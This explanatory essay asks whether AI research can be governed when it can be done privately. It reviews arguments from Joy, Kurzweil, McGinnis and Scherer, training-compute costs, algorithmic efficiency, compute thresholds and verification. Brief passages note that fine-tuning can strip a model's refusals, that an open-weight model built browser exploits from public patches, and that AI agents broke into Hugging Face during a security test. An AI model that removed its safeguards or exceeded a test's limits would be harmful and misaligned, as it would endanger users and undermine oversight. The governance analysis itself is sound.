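# Can AI research be governed if it can be done in private? Monitoring, dual-use precedents and the arms-race argument

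## What is the argument that AI research cannot be governed?

AI governance means steering how people develop and use artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards, company rules and agreements between states. Since the 1990s, some writers have doubted that any of these can control AI research. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. AI research, on this view, needs only skilled people and ordinary computers, so a government that banned it could not tell who was obeying. Some of these writers conclude that careful people should race to build advanced AI first, since nobody can stop careless people from building it.

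*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI models, measured in operations or chips. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data, and a *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people actually want. A system can be misaligned without being hostile, for example if it follows a badly stated goal literally. *Dual-use* technology has peaceful and harmful uses that are hard to separate. *Verification* is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is following agreed rules.

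### The argument in four steps

1. AI research needs few distinctive or visible inputs.
2. Governments cannot enforce a rule against activity that they cannot see.
3. Restrictions on AI research therefore bind only people who work in the open and obey the law.
4. So the safest course is for careful developers to reach advanced AI first.

Steps 1 to 3 conclude that governments cannot govern AI research, while step 4 is advice to developers. Someone who thinks AI research is impossible to police may still expect a race to make matters worse, in which case the sensible response might be to work on defences. Others may want to race even if they think research is easy to monitor, because a rival state does not want to stop. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

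Step 2 is also wrong to treat enforcement as all-or-nothing. A rule still changes what people do if half its violators are caught, or if breaking it is slow and expensive. How much that matters depends on the harm a single undetected violator could cause, so the people who worry most about advanced AI have the most reason to find partial enforcement inadequate.

### From relinquishment to state support

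The claim about incentives is older than the claim about equipment. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction author, predicted that progress towards greater-than-human intelligence would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". This reasoning does not depend on secrecy, since a government might know about all of its rival's laboratories and still be no better able to close them.

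*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the claim about equipment to a wide public. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with the newer fields of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines). Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. He argued that the newer technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone.

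Joy thus accepted step 1, but he called for "relinquishment" rather than racing, meaning an agreement to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. He thought verification would be difficult but possible. It would resemble the regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and would cover computer networks as well as physical sites. It would also need scientists willing to blow the whistle and new protections for trade secrets, so that companies could tolerate the inspections. Joy conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy. His most useful observation is that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell from legitimate work. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from dual use, which can make the purpose of a large, conspicuous laboratory as ambiguous as that of a small one.

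The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared many of Joy's fears but thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, where less responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the dangerous expertise. This is step 3 stated plainly, but Kurzweil did not take step 4 either. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not make anything able to copy itself in the natural environment, along with regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He offered computer viruses as a test case, estimating their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computer networks. The comparison is weak for AI because computer viruses seldom kill anybody, though Kurzweil argued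 that a deadlier threat would draw a more intense response.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) moved the question into international relations. An intelligence explosion is a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Opponents of regulation had argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where the nuclear comparison fails, and in an extended abstract on the same theme, Shulman and Armstrong found that it fails in two opposite directions.

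Limits on AI research look harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. The research can be done with skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would need to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating state. Violations also look harder to punish. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that builds a bomb, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. However, states have more to gain from an agreement on AI. Deterrence has kept the arrival of each new nuclear power tolerable, whereas an intelligence explosion would expose every state to a catastrophic accident or to domination by the winner. Shulman and Armstrong did not conclude that control was hopeless, because they thought the benefit might justify the intrusion and early AI systems might one day help with enforcement.

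*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), an essay by a law professor at Northwestern University, comes closest to making the complete argument in a single text. McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage", by institutions no richer than colleges, while a nuclear bomb takes infrastructure that few groups other than states can afford. There are also many routes to human-level AI and few to a bomb, so an inspector would not know which work to look for. McGinnis therefore called a global treaty a nonstarter and doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents. He also dismissed Joy's idea of a Hippocratic oath for scientists, arguing that many would refuse it, governments would not let their researchers honour it, industry would pay people to break it, and even the sincere could not predict which discoveries would matter.

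McGinnis proposed instead that the United States fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of scientists would judge proposals, much as they do for medical grants. The programme would start small. If the resulting systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help find defences against less friendly ones. He admitted that success was not guaranteed. His proposal is a moderate version of step 4. It rests on the political judgement that the United States and other advanced industrial nations would handle the dangers more responsibly than anyone else. That judgement is separate from the claim that AI research can be done in private.

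McGinnis also expected computers to become about a million times more powerful within thirty years. This forecast makes AI research in a garage more plausible, because anyone could soon have a computer as powerful as an earlier supercomputer. But garage researchers would not necessarily catch up with the frontier. If the most capable systems always require the largest machines anyone can afford, cheaper chips will help the largest developers as well as hobbyists, and the hobbyists will remain behind.

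### Scherer's four features

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the most careful account of why AI research and development might escape regulators, listing four features that could make it difficult to regulate. Scherer, a lawyer, still thought regulation was possible.

AI development can be *discreet* because it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer thought that even McGinnis had overstated the resources required, since anyone with a modern personal computer and an internet connection could contribute from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Development can also be *diffuse*, with contributors scattered across the world and no organisation in common. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Users had made more than 18,000 changes to it by April 2015, and on one day that month nine people made nineteen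 changes from Switzerland, France, the United States, India and undisclosed locations.

It can be *discrete*, meaning that people make the components separately, at different times and with no plan to combine them. A developer may build a system largely from off-the-shelf parts whose makers never foresaw that use. Finally, AI systems can be *opaque*. A system built on other firms' secret code may contain a defect that neither its buyers nor the companies that build on it can find. By contrast, a car has some 30,000 parts, but mechanics and parts makers understand how they work together.

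Only discreetness bears directly on step 1. Diffuseness makes it hard for one country to act alone, because work can continue elsewhere. Scherer added that firms could move development abroad if they found the rules at home too intrusive. The other two features mostly make it hard to assign blame or spot a flaw, and those problems would remain even if the location of every AI laboratory were known. A commentary from IEET, a technology ethics institute, called diffuseness and opacity the most serious of the article's four features.

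Scherer himself thought discreetness mattered less than it seemed, because the important advances may not come from people working in secret. Large companies were already buying up AI companies; Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that large companies would have an even greater advantage if computing power proved crucial, and that governments and big corporations might then be the only builders of strong AI for many years. Since then, frontier models have come to depend on very large training runs, which cost far more than any hobbyist could pay. This need for computing power is now the main reason to doubt step 1, at least for the most capable systems.

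He also proposed a legal route around step 2. An agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable even if they had not been negligent. Such a rule can influence developers who have never been inspected, because they can be held liable once the harm comes to light. It works for ordinary accidents but offers little against the disaster that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind, since there might be no functioning court left to enforce it.

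### Three meanings of "private"

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "private", which covers three quite different situations.

In the first, the garage, a hobbyist or small group works out of sight with modest equipment. Steps 1 to 3 fit this case best. In the second, a company keeps its methods and results private, though the public knows its name and address, and often roughly what it is building. Muehlhauser described this kind of privacy in an online question session when he was head of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with safe AI. He said that much of the most important progress went unshared because it happened at companies such as Google and Facebook, where researchers did not have to publish as they did at universities. In the third, a state runs a secret project, with a government's money and its power to keep secrets.

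Hobbyists, companies and secret state projects each call for a different observer. Only some form of domestic surveillance could find the hobbyist. A government can legally require a company to disclose what it is doing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration regimes for frontier models as part of the legal infrastructure that must exist before detailed rules can have much effect. This responds directly to step 2, because how much a government can see depends partly on what it requires people to disclose. Such a law can't expose a secret state project, because the government that would enforce the law is hiding the project. Other states have to rely on intelligence or on a treaty with verification.

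The three can also turn into one another. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected the armed forces of powerful countries to take over private AI projects once they understood what was at stake. He thought this might not happen if capabilities leapt unexpectedly, or if developers stayed hidden long enough or fled to a country that would shelter them. He noted that better government surveillance makes secret development less likely.

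People who argue that AI research cannot be governed often make the mistake of combining the capability of a company or state with the secrecy of a hobbyist on a laptop. The danger they have in mind is a frontier system, so they have to show that one actor could build such a system in secret.

### What racing has to assume

Suppose steps 1 to 3 are true. Step 4 still needs several further assumptions, and the sources disagree about most of them.

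Careful developers must be able to get ahead and stay there. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* describes a careful Dr. Good, who works out the principles of AI but waits to build a superintelligence until the safety tests are done. If Good has published the work, a careless Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches on a superintelligence first. The careful team's lead therefore depends on secrecy, so a careful company that races must become private in the second sense, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it is still careful.

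Competition also makes it harder to stay cautious. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that giving AI systems more computing power speeds up progress but also makes close human supervision infeasible. The winner collects most of the gain, while everyone shares the risk of an accident, so those who worry least about the risk tend to lead. Shulman and Armstrong built a game-theoretic model of this effect, which the later discussion of racing covers.

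The case for racing also depends on how large an advantage the winner would gain. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats an overwhelming first-mover advantage from superintelligence as possible, but warns that the comparison with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how quickly the effects would arrive. Without such an advantage, the careful developer's victory does not remove the threat, because if anyone can build dangerous AI in a garage, somebody can still do so afterwards. The winner would have to find and stop these people, or make their systems harmless. Finding and stopping them would require the monitoring that is impossible according to step 2. Advocates of racing can reply that advanced AI would make such monitoring feasible, as Shulman and Armstrong suggested it might. But then AI research would be ungovernable only temporarily, and it would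 matter a good deal whether existing tools could contain the threat until monitoring became feasible.

The wish for a safe first system also leaves open how to get one. Muehlhauser held that the first superhuman AI must be safe because there might be no second chance. He recommended that safety research outpace capabilities research, and he approved when a questioner declined to support work on strong AI.

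Finally, somebody has to decide who the careful people are. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first, and a Chinese officer could reason the same way about the United States.

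In 2010 McGinnis cited the institute that Muehlhauser led, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an authority for the view that relinquishing AI was infeasible. Its present head, Malo Bourgon, has been a guest on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about whether chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could gain time, and whether resignation is part of the danger.

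## How much does it cost to build a capable AI model?

The cost depends on whether the builder wants the best model in the world or one that matches last year's best. Building the best model takes a large company's money and chips. Matching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year once the best models have passed it, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. People who think AI requires enormous data centres and people who expect dangerous AI from a garage can both be right, because the first group is usually thinking of the best models and the second of how cheap older models become to match.

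### Reaching the frontier

Developers usually keep their training figures from competitors, so outsiders have had to guess. Anthropic disclosed some of its own on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from each unit of compute.

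The figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the disclosure. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov had earlier guessed that the company's mid-sized Opus 4 models took the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used to compare computing power, but halved that guess after the disclosure.

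A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental, which a great many companies and almost any state could afford. This estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour, though prices vary. One H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about four months on 25,000 H100s.

Besides the final training run, a frontier developer pays for staff, data, experiments, failed runs and the compute that serves customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone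 else for chips, and expects total capital spending on AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

Kaplan's disclosure therefore suggests that a single frontier model costs less than outsiders had thought. Running a frontier company is still expensive, because much of the money goes into finding the methods that keep the final training run small.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

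To measure algorithmic progress, researchers have to compare models released years apart. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, make this difficult because a test that challenges one generation of models is trivial for the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

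Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of FLOP used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models whose developer used the same recipe at several sizes, so that only compute differed. Three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

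The estimate is uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. The original Llama family implies a fivefold yearly fall, Llama 2 a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of around three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least compute any model had used so far to reach each level of capability. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The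 paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

That method suits this purpose because a latecomer cares about the least compute known to be enough to reach a level. But if the first developer to reach a level wasted compute, as many people believe xAI did with Grok 3, the next one looks more efficient than it is. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author replied that the compute required still fell 16- to 26-fold at levels without such models. Sixfold is a reasonable middle figure, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

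### Eight chips, four years later

Suppose a small group owns one server with eight H100s, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Together the chips do about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful floating-point operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 1,000 years.

If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, after four years it will have fallen about 1,300-fold (6⁴), to 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. The same eight chips would then need about nine months.

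The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time on eight H100s after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no fall) | Low end of Ho and colleagues | 1,000 years |
| 3× | Low end of the cluster in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 12 years |
| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 9 months |
| 20× | One-year forecast in MIRI's post | 2 days |
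| 60× | Highest average in MIRI's post | 40 minutes |

Forty minutes is not believable, which suggests that the fastest rates can't hold for four years or can't hold down to eight chips. There is also good reason to doubt the sixfold rate at that scale, because Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve equally fast for runs of 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP and lacked the data to check. Many innovations help big runs far more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In an example with invented numbers, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, a group with eight chips will get only a fraction of it.

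Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress could come from better data rather than better algorithms. A small group can't copy a data set that a company keeps private. If a larger model wrote the data, the small training run's total doesn't include what somebody paid for that model's compute.

Memory is another limit. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Even compressed to half a byte each, those parameters would fill 1,500 gigabytes. To fit on the server, an equally capable model would have to be much smaller, as well as cheaper to train.

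The extrapolation also assumes that frontier companies keep discovering new methods and that these methods spread beyond them, since discovering methods also takes compute. "The same capability" here means the same benchmark scores, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and may miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

In other ways, the example is too cautious. Chips improve, so a server bought in 2030 should be faster than one bought in 2026. Many organisations also own more than eight chips. A thousand H100s would take about eight years to train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, but under three months after two years of sixfold annual progress. Mid-sized companies and minor states should therefore be able to afford capable models years before individuals working at home can.

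### Starting from someone else's model

Most people who want a capable model do not need to train one from scratch. They can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and pay only for the hardware to run it. The developer cannot recall or disable downloaded copies, even if somebody later finds a dangerous use for the model. Any safeguards that run on the developer's servers do not apply to those copies.

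The best of these free models are a few months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases had trailed by two to six months at launch.

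Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months from January 2026, up from three months in its earlier measurement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, which developers have not seen. One likely explanation is that public test questions end up in training data, which would mean the shorter lags understate the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, so the actual gap may be larger than any of these figures.

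Models that fit on modest hardware are weaker. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison (2025) quoted, judged OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card and the larger gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent that could run on a single H100. The larger model beat o3-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI had released about six months before, but fell short of o3 and o4-mini. That gap of about six months understates its lag behind OpenAI's best model, which was already ahead of o3-mini. These rankings are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what a home computer can run now.

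Whoever has a model's weights can also change them by *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples. This can teach the model a specialism or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the eight-chip server could finish in 17 hours.

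Larger efforts of the same kind can improve a model substantially. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, using Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic achieved these gains largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This training can take a great deal of compute, so a small group could not achieve all of these gains.

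*Distillation* is cheaper still for what it delivers. A developer collects a large model's outputs and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model can copy worked solutions that the large one may have needed long trial and error to find. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and scores 97.3 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, according to CodeSOTA. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scores 94.3 percent. On a coding test, R1 scores 65.9 percent and the distilled version scores 62.1 percent. The small model could be further behind on other tasks, because distillation works unusually well for mathematics and code, and good models score too close to the maximum on MATH-500 for the test to separate them clearly.

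If the large model's weights are public, nobody can prevent distillation. If customers can reach it only through the company's servers, the company can look for suspicious bulk use and cut it off. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, reports Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 owed its gains to original design work, and argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the accusation because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is weak evidence, since K3.1 Pro started from K3 and outsiders don't know how well the defences work. The dispute matters for governance because leaders who guard access to their models can slow followers who depend on those models' outputs, but not followers who make their own discoveries.

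### What this does to compute thresholds

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a threshold is attractive because developers can tell before training whether they will exceed it, and because it spares small companies and universities. But as training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold may no longer cover models it was meant to catch. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after.

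Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this has already happened at the top of the market. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models. He also said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient.

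If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the gains cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. This takes about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about nine months if it improves twentyfold. Each further cut also brings more developers under the law, many of them with harmless models, until it covers the universities it was written to spare.

A training threshold also misses capability gained in other ways. A distilled model gains skills from a larger one without repeating the larger model's training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also describes capability as a curve that rises with the compute spent on a task, so a model below the legal threshold can do more for a user who pays for longer runs.

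Lawmakers can use compute as a first filter and add tests of what models can do. 凤凰网 reports that McCandlish favours rules that look at capabilities and at how fast AI is speeding up research. Lawmakers can also regulate by company, because a developer that spends billions on AI is easy to identify even if each of its models falls below the compute threshold. Neither approach catches an unknown group that trains a dangerous model on a small cluster, which is the case the argument from private research depends on.

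International agreements that rely on counting chips also become less effective as algorithms improve. In the discussion of Kaplan's figures, backslashN worried that a plan to publish new algorithms while monitoring every large cluster would fail if unmonitored clusters were already big enough. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. On Nesov's numbers, if the best 2026 methods need a third of the compute used for Fable 5.0, matching that model still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, or thousands of chips running for months. Chip counting would therefore still work for the current frontier, but it would eventually stop working for any given level of capability.

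### Does it matter if the frontier moves too?

The best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, and open models are always catching up, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models. If a group matches the 2026 frontier in 2030, banks, governments and software companies will by then be using the AI of 2030, so today's most alarming capability might be about as threatening as an old computer virus.

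This argument is good when defenders can use their lead before attackers catch up. A software company with early access to a stronger model can search its own code for flaws and repair them before an open-weight model of the same strength appears. By Raschka's figures, it would typically have two to six months to do this, and its customers would also need to install the repairs.

Defenders often can't install security fixes soon enough. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers in an October 2026 study gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes, which show where the flaws were, to build working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would have closed that gap, but a more capable model on the defender's side would not have.

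A lead in AI also helps defenders less when the attack needs only a fixed level of skill and the defence is physical. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, a better model does not make that pathogen milder, and people still need vaccines, masks and hospital beds. Where one successful attack could kill millions, stopping nearly all attacks may not be enough.

The argument weakens further if governments slow or stop frontier development, because latecomers then gain on the leader. Another participant in the discussion of Kaplan's figures concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped. But the latecomers' progress partly depends on the leaders' research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45.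 On that formula, halving experiment compute while keeping labour constant would slow progress by about 27 percent. Restrictions on the leaders would then also slow, but not stop, the fall in costs for everyone who copies them.

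## Can a small private group advance AI research?

A small group with a few chips can discover useful methods for training AI. But it will usually struggle to confirm that a method works in a frontier model, and it can't make discoveries as fast as a leading company. Both limits exist because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and larger models take more compute.

### What past discoveries cost

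Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that later proved useful. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first main stage of training, drawn from two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their earlier versions. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

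About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. A limit of around 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. At 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, eight H100s would perform that many in 3.6 days and could complete a hundred projects of that size in a year.

Some of the most important methods took much less:

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
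|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of a Transformer's calculations | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |

A quarter of the innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results were as good without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

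These figures leave out the failures. A paper reports the experiments that worked and perhaps a few that didn't, and Barnett had no way to count the abandoned projects behind it. Many of the researchers also worked at large companies (the Transformer came from Google), where they had expert colleagues and could get more chips if an idea looked promising. However, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

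Discoveries are also taking more compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026, or a year and a half on a server with eight H100s, and 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or ten years on the same server. So the finding that half of the innovations needed little compute describes a period that is partly over. It also covers only pretraining methods in open models, because closed companies seldom publish theirs.

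### Why small tests can mislead

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as saying that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Small experiments can also miss ideas that help large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

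An earlier estimate held that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the individual improvements had less than doubled training efficiency. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Even with improvements from other studies included, the total gain was below 100-fold at small scale.

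They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The earlier version of the rule was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from small models.

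The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so this is a long extrapolation. But if it is even roughly right, it gives more reason to doubt that a group with eight chips gets the full sixfold yearly fall in training costs.

Barnett seems to disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about the Transformer, which took few resources to develop but needed scale to show its full value. Both can be right, because a small group could have invented it and measured a respectable gain without knowing that the gain would grow to several hundredfold. If the group had published, companies with far more chips would have benefited most.

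Researchers might also have found methods that favour large models because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility, noting that developers were rapidly increasing their training compute throughout the period. Researchers who expected to keep working at a small scale might look for different methods and find them. DeepSeek offers some support for this idea, since American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its V3 model, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is accurate, 2.8 million chip-hours is 40 years on an eight-chip server, so DeepSeek shows what a mid-sized company can do under constraint but is little evidence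 of what a small private group could do.

Thinking of a method, programming it and trying it on a small model are therefore the cheap stages of research. Confirming that the method works at scale is expensive. So is testing it alongside the other methods in a modern system, which is necessary because the gains from different improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their separate tests, they got 21.7-fold, nearly three times the gain they measured when they combined the changes. A small group can publish a promising idea and let a company do the expensive testing, but then the research is no longer private.

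### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rough answer:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. The exponents add to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent, because the extra researchers share the same chips.

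Suppose a group has as much research labour as a leading company but a thousandth of its research compute. The group would progress at 1,000^−0.45, or about 4.5 percent, of the company's rate, so it would need about 22 years to make the progress the company makes in one. To keep up, it would need about 285 times as much labour, which is 1,000^(0.45/0.55).

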